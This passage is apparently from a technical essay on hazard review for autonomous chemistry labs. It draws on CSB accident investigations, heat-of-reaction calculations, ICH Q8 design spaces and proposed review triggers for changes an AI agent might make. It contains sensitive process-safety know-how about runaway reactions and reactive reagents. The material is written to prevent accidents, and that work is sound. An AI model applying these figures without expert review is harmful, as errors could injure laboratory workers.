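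This was a change of equipment, not of recipe, but an agent could easily make a similar argument. It might propose a reaction because it closely resembles one the laboratory has already approved. That argument would hold only if the approved reaction had been studied properly and both reactions had the same hazard. At the Louisville plant, tests in 2012 had shown that temperature and pressure rose rapidly when the ingredients of one product were heated in a closed vessel. The company assumed that only that product could behave this way and did not test the others.

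Gyenes and Carson discuss Morton and Synthron together in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*. They argue that even the smallest change can upset a reactive process, so a company should consider every change for review and apply the full procedure if there is any doubt. When an agent changes something in every experiment, considering every change is realistic only if software does the first check.

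### Improvised remedies

In a 2001 safety bulletin, also called *Management of Change*, the board describes two other accidents, both from 1998, in which staff were trying to fix a problem.

The CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore made a detergent ingredient using aluminium chloride as a catalyst. About three months before the accident, the plant switched from adding the catalyst directly to adding powdered aluminium, which turned into aluminium chloride inside the reactor. The powder was denser, and at first operators added too much of it. The stirrer couldn't keep it suspended, so it settled as sludge and blocked the outlet at the bottom.

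Staff tried to clear the blockage with high-pressure nitrogen and then with oil, but neither worked. A chemist tested the sludge with water and found that it gave off heat and a white gas, but he still judged water to be a suitable solvent. An engineer calculated that adding a large amount of water quickly would absorb the heat, and they recommended eight parts of water to one of sludge. When operators added the water, the recorded temperature rose by only 5 to 10 °C and then levelled off, so the two men went home. The temperature sensor was in a stagnant pipe outside the reactor, so it did not show how hot the contents were.

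That evening two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. One of them wrote a single line of instructions, which the night shift took to mean continuous steam. Minutes after an operator turned it on, the steam reacted with the aluminium and aluminium chloride in the sludge, and the reactor exploded. Four people were hurt, and the damage came to about $13 million.

The original change of catalyst caused the blockage, and the attempts to clear it caused the explosion. Water and steam were both new to that reactor in those conditions, so using either one was a change to the process. People easily overlook this because they think of cleaning as maintenance.

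A self-driving laboratory could have the same problem with a blocked needle. Suppose a reviewer approved the robot's usual water rinse for its needles when it was running the carbonate reaction. If the agent later switches to sodium hydride and this clogs a needle, the usual rinse will release hydrogen. The agent might also try something new, such as more water or warmer water. A review of the sodium hydride proposal should therefore cover cleaning and fault recovery, and the software should treat an unplanned remedy as a new proposal.

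The other accident in the 2001 bulletin killed six people at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. After a storm cut the power, staff had to empty a tall steel drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. The outside of the drum felt cool and its sensors read about 110 °C, so they decided it was safe to open. The sensors measured only the outside, and the core was still hot enough to burst into flames when it met the air. A calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

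The board found that neither case was an emergency and that both left time to investigate more thoroughly. At Equilon, about 37 hours passed between the power failure and the fire, yet no engineer attended the meeting where staff decided what to do. Nearly all the changes an agent will propose also leave time for review. Waiting a day to try sodium hydride means some idle time for the laboratory, but the carbonate reaction does not become more dangerous in the meantime. The exception is a fault during a reaction, when the equipment may need to act within seconds. The laboratory should approve a safe response to such faults before the run starts, so that neither the agent nor a tired technician has to invent one.

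### How far the comparison with an agent holds

Agents may change recipes for reasons similar to those at these plants. Synthron's managers wanted to save time and had run short of a solvent. An agent may combine two runs to save instrument time or replace a solvent that has run out, though more often it will be trying to improve the yield. Optimisation software also tends to change several things at once, and each change could look harmless on its own, as at Synthron.

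Scale is the clearest difference. Synthron's reactor was about 28 million times larger than one of the 0.2-millilitre wells on Liu and colleagues' plate, and it held about two tonnes of material when the reaction ran away. That was less than half of the PSM standard's 10,000-pound threshold for flammable liquids, so the process was dangerous even below the threshold. Still, the realistic dangers in a laboratory are smaller, such as a fire, a burst vial or a release of toxic gas.

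A robot can also work through the night in an empty room. The Synthron explosion hurt workers beside the building, office staff in a trailer and two people driving past. An empty room protects people during the run, but it also means that nobody will hear a hiss or notice a strange smell. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists pressure alarms, automatic cooling and an automatic shut-off for the initiator among the safeguards that Synthron lacked. An unattended laboratory needs some equivalent of these, because an operator can't step in.

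These accidents are evidence of how reviews fail, but they can't show how often an unreviewed change leads to an accident, because the board investigates disasters and nobody counts the changes that cause no trouble. Synthron, for example, had increased its batch sizes by trial and error before, apparently without an explosion.

Small experiments can also give false confidence about larger ones. At CONDEA Vista, the gas from the chemist's test escaped freely into the laboratory, but in the reactor it was much more confined. Morton made six trial batches of its dye, the largest of 425 gallons, and controlled the temperature in all of them. The plant took those results as evidence that a runaway was not a concern. An agent could produce thousands of uneventful runs in tiny wells, and these might similarly reassure a chemist who wanted to make 50 grams of the product.

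## Writing down what has been reviewed

The exemption for replacements in kind can't be applied until someone has written a design specification for the replacement to satisfy. A chemical plant normally has one, but an agent given only a goal and a stockroom does not. A goal such as "raise the yield" doesn't specify which reagents are acceptable. The laboratory could argue that every swap is exempt because no specification forbids it, which would allow the agent to add sodium hydride without review. It could also argue that no swap is exempt because there is no specification to satisfy, which would require a review even for a new drum of potassium carbonate.

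The approved limits have to state how far the agent may depart from the recipe that the reviewers first approved. That recipe gives only one temperature, one concentration and one reaction time, so the agent would depart from it as soon as it tuned anything.

Paragraph (d) in the eCFR requires an employer to compile written process safety information before starting a hazard analysis. If the original technical information no longer exists, the employer may develop it during the analysis. A laboratory that starts from a published procedure often lacks technical information too, since such procedures seldom report how much heat the reaction gives off.

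### What the approved limits contain

The table lists what a laboratory should record for a campaign, with the closest match in the standard.

| Entry | What to write down | Closest match in 1910.119(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Substances and grades | Every reagent, solvent and additive, with its purity, water content and physical form | (d)(1): hazards of the chemicals |
| Reaction type | The intended reaction and any known side reactions | (d)(2)(i)(B): process chemistry |
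| Expected products and gases | Products and by-products, and how much gas appears and when | (d)(1) and (d)(2)(i)(B) |
| Concentration | The range for each reactant | (d)(2)(i)(D): safe limits for compositions |
| Amount | The most that one vessel, and the whole room, may hold | (d)(2)(i)(C): maximum intended inventory |
| Order and rate of addition | What goes in first, how fast the rest follows, and what stops the feed | (d)(2)(i)(D): safe limits for flows |
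| Temperature | Upper and lower limits, and where decomposition begins | (d)(2)(i)(D) and (d)(1)(vi): thermal stability |
| Vessel and venting | Material, volume, pressure rating, and where the gas goes | (d)(3)(i)(A), (D) and (E): materials, relief and ventilation |
| Cooling capacity | How much heat the vessel can lose, with and without stirring | (d)(3)(i)(G): energy balances |
| Quench and waste | What stops the reaction, how fast to add it, and what may share the waste bottle | (d)(1)(vii): accidental mixing |

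Paragraph (d) does not name quenching, waste or the order of addition, so those matches are interpretations. Its requirement to evaluate the consequences of deviations applies to every row. For example, a limit of 80 °C is much more useful with a note on whether 85 °C would spoil the product or burst the vial.

Even the carbonate reaction needs most of these entries. Finely ground potassium carbonate has more surface area than a granular grade and will usually react faster. The reaction may give off no gas, but quenching it with acid will release carbon dioxide from the leftover carbonate, and the gas could burst a sealed vial.

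ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, includes a short form that a laboratory could adapt. It has spaces for the batch size, the heat of reaction, the gas produced, and the largest amount of unreacted material and when it occurs. The person filling it in also records what temperature the mixture would reach in a malfunction and what would happen then.

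### How hot the mixture could get

The adiabatic temperature rise gives the worst case for the intended reaction, in which all of its heat stays in the mixture:

adiabatic temperature rise = concentration × heat of reaction ÷ (density × heat capacity)

Concentration times heat of reaction is the heat released in each litre. Density times heat capacity is the heat needed to warm a litre by one degree. For a reaction that gives off 100 kJ/mol, at 1 mol/L in a typical organic solvent:

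(1 mol/L × 100 kJ/mol) ÷ (0.9 kg/L × 2.0 kJ/(kg K)) = 100 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 56 °C

At 2 mol/L the rise doubles to about 111 °C. Starting from 25 °C, the two mixtures would reach about 81 °C and 136 °C. Acetonitrile boils at about 82 °C, so in that solvent the more concentrated mixture would boil, or build up pressure if the vial were sealed.

Vessel size does not change this figure. At 1 mol/L, a 0.2-millilitre well holds only 20 joules of reaction heat and a litre flask holds 100,000, but both would warm by 56 °C if no heat escaped.

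The adiabatic temperature rise depends strongly on the reaction and the solvent. ESCIS gives typical heats of reaction of 55 kJ/mol for neutralising hydrochloric acid, 130 kJ/mol for a nitration and 560 kJ/mol for hydrogenating a nitroaromatic compound. At 1 mol/L in the same solvent, that hydrogenation would have an adiabatic rise of about 311 °C. Water has a heat capacity of 4.2 kJ/(kg K), so replacing it with this organic solvent at the same concentration would more than double the rise.

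The formula covers only the intended reaction. If the mixture gets hot enough to decompose, the decomposition adds its own heat, which is often far greater. *Synthesis Reaction Temperature Runaway (Near Miss)* (Marsh, 2023) describes a 1992 accident at a plant in Grimsby, England, that made ingredients for drugs. The intended reaction could warm the mixture by only 25 °C, but decomposition could warm it by 938 °C. The plant had earlier increased its batch size by 10% without an adequate change review, which slightly raised the temperature at the end of the reaction. During the accident, the temperature exceeded the sensor's range, so staff had no early warning. Two safety discs burst and the reactor vented fumes for about 20 minutes, but nobody was hurt. The approved limits should therefore include the decomposition temperature, and someone should check that the sensor can read that high.

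### Why the order and rate of addition matter

If cooling fails partway through a run, only the unreacted material in the vessel can still give off heat. Engineers call the temperature that the mixture would then reach the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction. Masaryk University's *Safety lecture* (2020) gives the formula:

maximum temperature = process temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise

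For the 1 mol/L mixture at 25 °C:

- with 20% unreacted, 25 + 0.2 × 56 ≈ 36 °C
- with 100% unreacted, 25 + 1.0 × 56 ≈ 81 °C.

The definition in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* leaves out reagent still in the syringe because it assumes that the feed stops as soon as cooling fails. If a robot keeps adding reagent after that, the real temperature could be higher than calculated, so the limits should state what stops the pump.

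Two runs with the same substances, amounts and temperature can therefore differ by 45 °C in how hot they would get after a cooling failure. The unreacted fraction begins at 100% if the robot puts everything in at the start, but stays low if it feeds in one reactant slowly and each portion reacts on arrival. Limits that left out the order and rate of addition would not distinguish between these runs.

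In one of ESCIS's cases, only the sequence went wrong. A plant was feeding acrylic acid and sodium persulfate, which starts the polymerisation, into a vessel at the same time. A faulty pump or a blocked inlet held back the persulfate, so the vessel had received 80% of the acrylic acid mixture but only 10% of the persulfate. A little more persulfate then set off a sudden polymerisation, and the mixture burst out through the vessel's gaskets. A robot with a partly blocked needle could create the same imbalance while its log showed a normal run.

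Slow addition helps only if the material reacts as fast as it is added, which a low temperature may prevent. ESCIS modelled a cooling failure in a sulfonation at three process temperatures. At 190 °C the mixture was already decomposing too quickly. At 90 °C so much unreacted material had built up that the failure led straight to decomposition. The middle temperature, 140 °C, left the most time to respond. *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* reports a similar pattern in its abstract, which describes an S-shaped curve for slow or strongly exothermic reactions.

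An agent might well lower the temperature to suppress a side product, and most people would take that for a cautious change. This is a good reason to set a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one.

### From a well to a flask

A reaction comes closer to these worst cases when its vessel loses heat more slowly. Heat production grows with the volume of the mixture, but heat loss grows only with its surface area. A litre is 5,000 times 0.2 millilitres, so a one-litre flask of the same shape as the well is about 17 times as wide (the cube root of 5,000) and has about a seventeenth as much surface per millilitre.

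A laboratory can measure the heat loss of its own vessels. AIChE (2025), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, recommends timing how long a warm vessel takes to lose half of its temperature difference from the surroundings. Suppose a litre of the example mixture takes 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. The heat it loses for each degree of difference is then:

0.693 × 0.9 kg × 2,000 J/(kg K) ÷ 1,800 s ≈ 0.7 watts

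The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which comes from the halving. If the reaction released its 100 kJ evenly over an hour, the flask would end up about 30 °C warmer than its surroundings. Spreading the same heat over four hours would reduce the difference to about 10 °C. In the one-hour run, a well that lost heat at the same rate per square centimetre would be only about 2 °C warmer than its surroundings.

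The agent's results would then correctly show that the reaction barely warms up in the well. In the flask, unless a slow feed limits the reaction, the temperature could rise by more than 30 °C, because a reaction typically runs two to three times as fast for every 10 °C increase.

This comparison is simplified. A stirred flask in a cooling bath loses heat much faster than one standing in air, and a well in the middle of a heated plate may lose heat more slowly than its size suggests. If the stirrer stops, the liquid may pass heat to the wall at only 10 to 20% of the normal rate, according to ESCIS. The cooling entry should therefore apply to a particular vessel at a stated volume, with and without stirring. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a British safety leaflet, advises companies to consider scale when they first move a process out of the laboratory and whenever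 they increase the quantities in it.

Waste and storage need the same attention. In another of ESCIS's cases, a plant left 2.6 tonnes of a molten product unstirred in a heated vessel over a weekend. Staff knew that about 1% of the product decomposed each day at 90 °C and accepted the loss. The heat from this slow decomposition could escape from a small laboratory sample, but it built up in the vessel, and the reactor burst on Sunday evening.

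### The pharmaceutical design space

Drug manufacturers also want to adjust a process without asking permission each time. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) describes one way to do this. ICH is the international body through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Under the guideline, a company may propose a "design space", a region of materials and process settings that it has shown to give a product of the right quality. Once the regulator approves the design space, moving within it does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally starts a regulatory procedure.

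The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* illustrates the benefit with a powder-blending step. In one version, the company must blend at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes and notify the regulator if it changes either number. In another, a design space lets it use any speed from 10 to 20 revolutions per minute and any time from 15 to 25 minutes. Even then, it must report an increase in scale of more than tenfold, and going from a well to a litre flask is a 5,000-fold increase.

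Approved limits would give an agent much the same freedom, and Q8 explains what data a company needs to get them approved. The company assesses which variables might affect the product and runs experiments to study them and their interactions. In its application, it describes the variables it considered, explains why it included the ones it did, and identifies any it never varied. It may run the experiments at small scale, but it then has to justify applying the results to production and discuss the risks of scaling up.

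The guideline bases this flexibility on the knowledge gained and "not the volume of data". This distinction matters for an agent because it can produce a lot of data with little effort. An optimiser tends to concentrate its runs where the yield looks promising, and measuring yield provides no information about heat.

Q8 also does not accept a collection of separately tested ranges as a design space. The reason, according to *Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016), which reproduces questions and answers on the guideline, is that experiments on one variable at a time may miss interactions. The heat formulas give an example. Suppose that the mixture decomposes at 150 °C and that the robot adds all the reactants at the start:

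| Process temperature | Concentration | Maximum temperature if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 1 mol/L | 81 °C |
| 50 °C | 1 mol/L | 106 °C |
| 25 °C | 2 mol/L | 136 °C |
| 50 °C | 2 mol/L | 161 °C |

The mixture stays below 150 °C if the agent raises either the temperature or the concentration, but not if it raises both. If the laboratory wrote its limits as "up to 50 °C" and "up to 2 mol/L", the agent could raise both and exceed 150 °C without breaking either limit. It would be better to limit the calculated maximum temperature, with a margin below 150 °C. Similarly, Q8 allows a company to describe a design space by a mathematical relationship.

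The comparison is limited because a design space protects the quality of a medicine, not the people making it. Q8 does not require a company to find the "edge of failure", beyond which the product no longer meets its requirements. For safety, a reviewer needs to know how close the reaction is to that edge, and the laboratory should find out with a purpose-built heat test, not by trial and error on the robot. A drug company also has a regulator to check its reasoning, whereas a laboratory usually approves its own limits. Q8's rules on applications don't cover drugs still in clinical research, and an agent often works at an even earlier stage, when people know least about the chemistry. The first approved limits for a campaign should therefore probably be narrow, and the laboratory can widen them as measurements come in.

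### How written limits go wrong

Limits copied from the equipment manuals are the quickest to fill in, but they can be too high for the reaction. A heating block rated to 150 °C would give every reaction a limit of 150 °C, including those that decompose at 120 °C. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, treats equipment limits and chemical compatibility as separate constraints and requires an operation to satisfy all of them at once. The record should still include the block's rating, because ESCIS advises designers to assume that a mixture could reach the temperature of whatever is heating it. If that would be dangerous, the laboratory should physically restrict the heater rather than rely on the agent to choose a lower setting.

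Chemical limits can also be badly wrong. T2 Laboratories was a chemical plant in Florida that exploded in 2007. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* estimates that its process was safe up to 100 °C, with a safety window between 100 °C and 200 °C. The plant regularly ran the process at up to about 190 °C. A fixed margin of this kind would have helped T2, but ESCIS warns against relying on one for a chemical reaction, because it ignores how far the temperature could climb after a failure. The maximum temperature calculation accounts for this rise.

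Missing data are harder to notice. If nobody has measured the heat of reaction, software may read the empty field as zero, and a reaction with zero heat passes every test. People make similar assumptions. Synthron relied on a condenser but had no record of its original capacity. Each value should be labeled as measured, estimated or unknown. An unknown value should either block the experiment or be replaced by a pessimistic one, such as 100% unreacted material.

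For a 0.2-millilitre well, a high estimate of these numbers based on similar reactions will usually be enough. A chemist could fairly object that nobody knows the actual values for a new reaction, and that measuring them for every campaign would take longer than the experiments. The laboratory can leave the measurement until someone wants to make a larger batch, as long as the limits don't allow a larger batch before the measurement is done.

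A test that found no heat does not prove that a sample is stable, because the temperature at which an instrument first detects decomposition depends on its sensitivity and on how fast it heats the sample. Tests on pure substances can also mislead. Nitroaromatic compounds, for example, decompose considerably faster in sulfuric acid than on their own. ESCIS prefers tests that make conditions more severe until the unwanted reaction happens, because these show how far normal conditions are from the ones that cause it.

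Finally, limits go out of date, sometimes because of changes that seem unrelated to the reaction. ESCIS describes a plant that had fitted a reactor with an extra cooling coil for another process, along with a stirrer that sat higher than usual. Six months after the plant removed the coil, someone accidentally moved the stirrer to its highest position during a check, and it no longer reached the liquid at the start of a batch. After a year of modifications, nobody had realised this could happen. The reactants settled in two layers. Because the temperature sensor was in the cold lower layer, the control system turned the steam heating fully on. When the rising liquid reached the stirrer, the layers mixed and reacted, and the reactor's cover ruptured.

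The eCFR text requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. A campaign may last only a week, so a laboratory should check its limits before each campaign and whenever someone alters the equipment. It should also record which version of the limits applied to each run, so that if a value later turns out to be wrong, staff can find every experiment that relied on it.

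## Deciding which changes need a fresh hazard review

Once a laboratory has written down its approved limits, software can identify which of an agent's proposals fall outside them. The laboratory still has to decide how much review each of those proposals needs, and Sandia's flowchart gives no criteria for that step. A full team would soon fall behind if it had to review them all, and a single chemist would sometimes have to judge an unfamiliar type of reaction alone. The laboratory therefore needs written triggers, which are conditions under which a proposed change requires a fresh hazard review, and a set level of review for each trigger.

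### The same chemical, or only the same job

OSHA exempts a replacement in kind because it satisfies the design specification. For a chemical, this means the same substance bought to the same written specification, so a different substance that does the same job doesn't qualify.

The exemption suits equipment better than chemicals. A valve with the same pressure rating, flow and material as the old one will behave much like it. But a new reagent can serve the same purpose as the old one and still react in ways the old one didn't.

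*Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of substitutes that do the same job but may bring different hazards. Sodium borohydride is a mild reducing agent that turns aldehydes and ketones into alcohols. Lithium aluminium hydride does this too, but it also attacks esters, amides and carboxylic acids, and the reaction may be violent. A specification for "a hydride reducing agent" would allow both. In the second example, from biology, a researcher replaces a cow protein in a binding test with its human equivalent, which may carry human disease.

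Reviewers can still give the agent some choice. According to Sandia's slides, an alternative counts as a replacement in kind if the specification expressly provides for it and it does not harm function or safety. The limits could therefore allow "potassium carbonate or sodium carbonate", as long as someone had considered both. Mattox and colleagues' sample form similarly allows either argon or nitrogen.

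Deciding is harder when the name on the bottle stays the same, or nearly the same. One exercise in Sandia's slides is to say whether ordering an ingredient from another supplier is a change. The slides don't give the answer, which depends on what the specification covers. If it sets the purity, water content and physical form, and the new supplier's certificate meets all three, the switch should not normally count as a change. But suppliers may make the same chemical by different routes, which leave different impurities. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) includes trace contaminants among the changes that researchers should learn to recognise. Traces of some metals make hydrogen peroxide decompose faster, for example, so a specification for peroxide should limit them.

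A change in a reagent's grade can change the hazard. Suppliers usually sell sodium hydride as a 60% dispersion in mineral oil, which helps protect it from moist air. They also sell a dry powder, about 95% pure, which ignites more easily and contains about 1.6 times as much hydride per gram. Both are listed as "sodium hydride" in a stock list, so the limits have to state which grade the reviewers considered.

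A different salt is a different substance, even if only one of its ions takes part in the intended reaction. Replacing copper chloride with copper nitrate introduces an oxidiser. Replacing a dry salt with its hydrate introduces water, which might do little in the carbonate reaction but would react with sodium hydride to release hydrogen.

The concentration of a stock solution is easy to overlook because robots measure liquids by volume. Mattox and colleagues' sample form allows up to 3.0 millilitres of a 1.7 mol/L solution of tert-butyllithium, which catches fire in air. This volume contains 5.1 millimoles of tert-butyllithium. If a technician refilled the bottle with a solution twice as strong, the robot could deliver 10.2 millimoles without exceeding the volume limit. The limits should give both volume and concentration, or the amount in moles.

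Stabilisers are probably the hardest case, because a purer grade may be more dangerous. Suppliers add an inhibitor to acrylic monomers to stop them polymerising in storage, and often to tetrahydrofuran (THF), a common solvent, to slow the formation of explosive peroxides. A chemist who bought the inhibitor-free grade for a cleaner reaction would lose that protection. The usual inhibitor in acrylic monomers also needs dissolved oxygen to work, so an agent that bubbled nitrogen through the monomer to keep air out would disable the inhibitor without changing the grade. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says manufacturers should control conditions that could deactivate inhibitors or stabilisers.

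An agent should not decide which chemicals are equivalent. The safest rule is to count a chemical as a replacement in kind only if it matches every property in the specification, and to refer any safety-relevant property that the specification leaves blank to a chemist.

### Criteria that laboratories already use

Mattox and colleagues work at the Molecular Foundry, a research facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Since 2016, chemists there have planned their reactions on a form that sets out what they may change on their own. The sample form allows heating between 150 and 250 °C, a reaction time of 10 minutes to 3 hours, and 0.5 to 2.0 grams of sodium borohydride. The 250 °C limit is well below 534 °C, the temperature at which sodium borohydride decomposes and releases all its hydrogen.

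Going outside these ranges is a "trigger for reevaluation", as is a chemical substitution, a larger reaction, different-sized equipment or a change in how the researcher contains the material. The researcher must then stop, assess the hazards of the change and discuss it with a supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This procedure is close to what an agent needs, and its use shows that a busy research laboratory can work with triggers. Mattox and colleagues don't report how often the triggers led to a review or whether accidents became less common, so their paper is better evidence that the method is practical than that it prevents harm.

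The American Chemical Society wrote its guide at the request of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, after a graduate student at Texas Tech University was badly injured in an explosion in 2010. The guide lists changes to look out for, including a different solvent, a new waste stream, an older or newer batch of material, and a starting material with one more functional group (a cluster of atoms that reacts in a characteristic way). It advises laboratories to set thresholds where these matter and to make clear who may authorise work beyond them, but it mostly lets laboratories choose the numbers. According to Gordon (2023), in *Safety Advisory Panel 2023 Meeting Report*, a society task force was revising the guide.

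Some universities do give numerical guidance. Wesleyan University tells its laboratory workers to stop and review a procedure after substituting any ingredient, and usually when the volume of chemicals triples (a 200% increase). The University of Illinois requires an assessment before any scale-up and limits each increase in a hazardous reaction to threefold, but allows larger increases for more routine reactions. If a reagent or condition changes, the researcher has to start again at small scale.

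Such a limit could have helped in the Texas Tech accident. Mattox and colleagues report that the student had scaled the reaction up a hundredfold, from 100 milligrams to 10 grams. Threefold increases would have required five steps, since four give only an 81-fold increase, and he would have had several chances to notice a problem while working with less material. Still, even a small sample of an explosive can injure someone.

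The *Lab Hazard Risk Assessment Trigger Grid* from the chemical company Dow also covers the types of hazard that a change introduces, such as oxidisers, peroxide formers, reproductive toxins and flammable gases, including gas generated by the reaction. It would probably flag both parts of the sodium hydride proposal but not the danger of combining them, so a list of hazard types needs a separate check on combinations.

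Dow's grid also includes new people, equipment and ventilation, and the American Chemical Society tells laboratories to watch for someone joining or leaving a team.

### Three levels of review

The levels and table below are a proposal that draws on the published criteria and on accidents. No regulator or professional body has adopted them, and a laboratory should adapt them to its own chemistry.

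- Level 1 is for changes inside the approved limits and replacements in kind. The robot runs the experiment and the software logs it.
- Level 2 is for most changes outside the limits. Someone screens the whole proposed recipe against the hazard data, with software if it helps, and a named chemist decides.
- Level 3 is for changes that could undermine the original study. A team reviews the altered process before the robot runs anything.

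| Proposed change | What can newly go wrong | Level of review | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagent or starting material | New gas, heat or by-products, or an unstable product | 2, or 3 if it is explosive or if more than milligrams of it react with air or water | Mattox and colleagues on hydrides; American Chemical Society safety levels |
| Solvent | It reacts with a reagent, boils sooner or warms up more from the same heat | 2, or 3 if there are reports of a dangerous reaction in the mixture | American Chemical Society; Sheng and Yang on sodium hydride |
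| Catalyst | The same heat comes out faster, or leftover catalyst keeps working in the waste | 2 | Sandia's catalyst exercise |
| Reaction type | New products, gases, heat and ways to decompose | 3 | The earlier study no longer applies |
| Stoichiometry (the proportions of reactants) | More heat, or leftover reagent that reacts later | 1 inside the range, 2 outside | U.S. Chemical Safety Board on Synthron |
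| Addition order or rate | Unreacted material builds up | 1 for a rate inside the range, otherwise 2 | Morton loaded all its ingredients at once |
| Temperature | Decomposition if hotter, build-up of unreacted material if colder | 1 inside both limits, 2 outside | Mattox and colleagues; ESCIS on sulfonation |
| Scale | Heat escapes more slowly, and there is more material to burn or leak | 1 up to the reviewed amount, 2 up to three times that, 3 beyond | University of Illinois; Wesleyan University |
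| Vessel | Weaker cooling, a blocked vent or a wall that the mixture attacks | 2 | Mattox and colleagues on equipment size and containment |
| Work-up (isolating the product) | Quenching gives off heat or gas, or drying decomposes the product | 2 | Heat and gas can appear after the reaction has finished |
| Waste | Leftovers react in a shared bottle | 2 | American Chemical Society; Mattox and colleagues on shared equipment |

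When a proposal meets several triggers, the highest level applies. The condition on air- and water-reactive reagents comes from the American Chemical Society's four chemical safety levels, which rank laboratories by their hazards. Milligram amounts of these reagents belong to the third level, and larger amounts to the fourth, along with explosives and novel hazards.

The vessel, work-up and waste rows are there because much of the danger lies outside the reaction. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals between 1980 and 2001, only 25% began in a reactor, and the rest began in many other kinds of equipment. Mattox and colleagues describe how such an accident could happen in a laboratory when two researchers share a cold trap, which collects vapours. If one leaves a basic residue in the trap and the other collects hydrochloric acid there, the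 residue and the acid react, although each experiment was safe on its own. A robot that sends every experiment's waste to one bottle creates the same risk.

Missing hazard data should raise the level by one. AIChE's *Process Change* (2025) describes an accident at a contract manufacturer in Belle, West Virginia. The client had originally specified one type of dryer, but the site used another, and nobody studied how the material would behave when heated in it. In December 2020 the material decomposed in the dryer and exploded, killing one person and injuring two. The client had information about the hazard but had not communicated it clearly to the manufacturer. A laboratory should therefore treat data as missing if the reviewers don't have it, even if it exists elsewhere. Under the proposed table, the change of dryer would start at level 2 and move to level 3 because the heat study was missing.

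In a small well, a deliberately high estimate can count as data, since otherwise almost every new reaction would go to level 3. The scale row needs a similar exception. Going from 0.2 millilitres to 1 millilitre is a fivefold increase, but a routine reaction hardly needs a team review for that. The laboratory could set a minimum volume below which scale alone never leads to level 3.

The sodium hydride proposal would go to level 3 because the robot would draw a water-reactive solid from a 10-gram jar and screening would find the published warnings about DMF. But the chemist at level 2 could still spend ten minutes changing the proposal so that someone weighs out milligram portions beforehand and the agent uses THF, which doesn't react with sodium hydride in this way. The revised proposal would stay at level 2 if nothing else raised it. The chemist should always be free to reject a proposal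 or make it safer, and would need a team only to approve the original mixture.

Unexpected behaviour can make a review necessary even when the agent has proposed no change. Mattox and colleagues require researchers to stop if a reaction behaves unexpectedly, even within the approved limits. Wesleyan's examples include a rise in pressure, a faster reaction and an unexpected by-product. Mattox and colleagues also describe a 2016 accident at the University of Hawaii, in which a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded and a researcher lost an arm. She had changed the method without a risk assessment and had noticed a small ignition the day before. A robot can only stop for signs that it measures, so the laboratory should at least compare temperature and pressure with expected values and suspend the campaign if they differ by more than a set amount.

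### Why a new type of reaction needs a team

In a level 2 review, the chemist mostly compares the new recipe with the approved one and considers what the differences could cause. This works for a new base in a familiar reaction because most of the earlier study still applies, but with a new type of reaction there is very little to compare.

Suppose the carbonate reaction makes an amine by attaching a nitrogen-containing molecule to a carbon atom. When the yield stops rising, the agent proposes to make the same amine by treating a nitro compound with hydrogen over a metal catalyst. The laboratory may already have everything it needs, but the reviewers of the carbonate reaction never considered a supply of hydrogen gas, or a used catalyst that can ignite solvent vapour in air. A nitro compound also turns into an amine in stages, and some of the intermediates can decompose violently if they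 build up.

This hydrogenation also gives off more heat. ESCIS's typical figure is 560 kJ/mol, more than five times the 100 kJ/mol in the earlier example, so the old safe concentration and feed rate no longer apply. Of the approved limits, only the physical facts about the vessel, such as its volume and pressure rating, would carry over. The reviewers would have to establish the products, gases, decomposition temperature, quench and waste again.

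This rule requires the laboratory to define "reaction type". One workable test is whether the same kinds of starting material form the same kind of bond. Under this test, switching from potassium carbonate to sodium hydride is still a change of reagent, but making the amine from a nitro compound is a change of reaction type. Mattox and colleagues ask researchers to write a balanced equation and list possible side reactions before they start, and a chemist could use these to settle doubtful cases.

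A reaction can also become much more dangerous without changing type. If the agent chose a starting material that also carried an azide, a group of three nitrogen atoms, the reaction would still form the intended bond, but the product might be explosive. The American Chemical Society's warning about an additional functional group applies here. The reagent row therefore includes starting materials, and explosive ones go to level 3.

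The rule on reaction types has a few exceptions. If a team has already reviewed the proposed reaction for the same equipment, substances and scale, moving to it is a switch between two approved campaigns, and one chemist can check that nothing has changed since the review. A close resemblance to a reviewed reaction is not enough, as the accident in Louisville showed.

### Testing the triggers on Synthron

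Synthron's explosion is a useful test of review rules because its managers made only small changes to the recipe. No ingredient's total changed by more than 12%, so a rule requiring review above a 15% difference would not have triggered a review for any of these changes.

The table shows how this trigger and several others would have responded. The figures come from the board's investigation. All the thresholds except the threefold one are illustrative.

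| Trigger | Synthron's batch | Review required? |
|---|---|---|
| A substance not in the recipe | None | No |
| Total of any ingredient more than 15% off | +12%, −12% and +6% | No |
| Three times the usual batch | 1.12 times | No |
| Boiling point at least 5 °C higher | Almost 5 °C | No |
| Monomer in the first load more than 15% off | +45% | Yes |
| Monomer concentration more than 15% off | +27% | Yes |
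| Peak heat output above cooling capacity | At least 2.3 times the usual output, and above capacity | Yes |

The threefold limit is meant for small experiments and does not protect a plant already running near its cooling limit. Wesleyan's rule on substitutions might have led to a review, since the managers replaced some of one solvent with another. But the chemist checked only the solvents and missed the extra monomer, so any review that is triggered has to cover the whole recipe.

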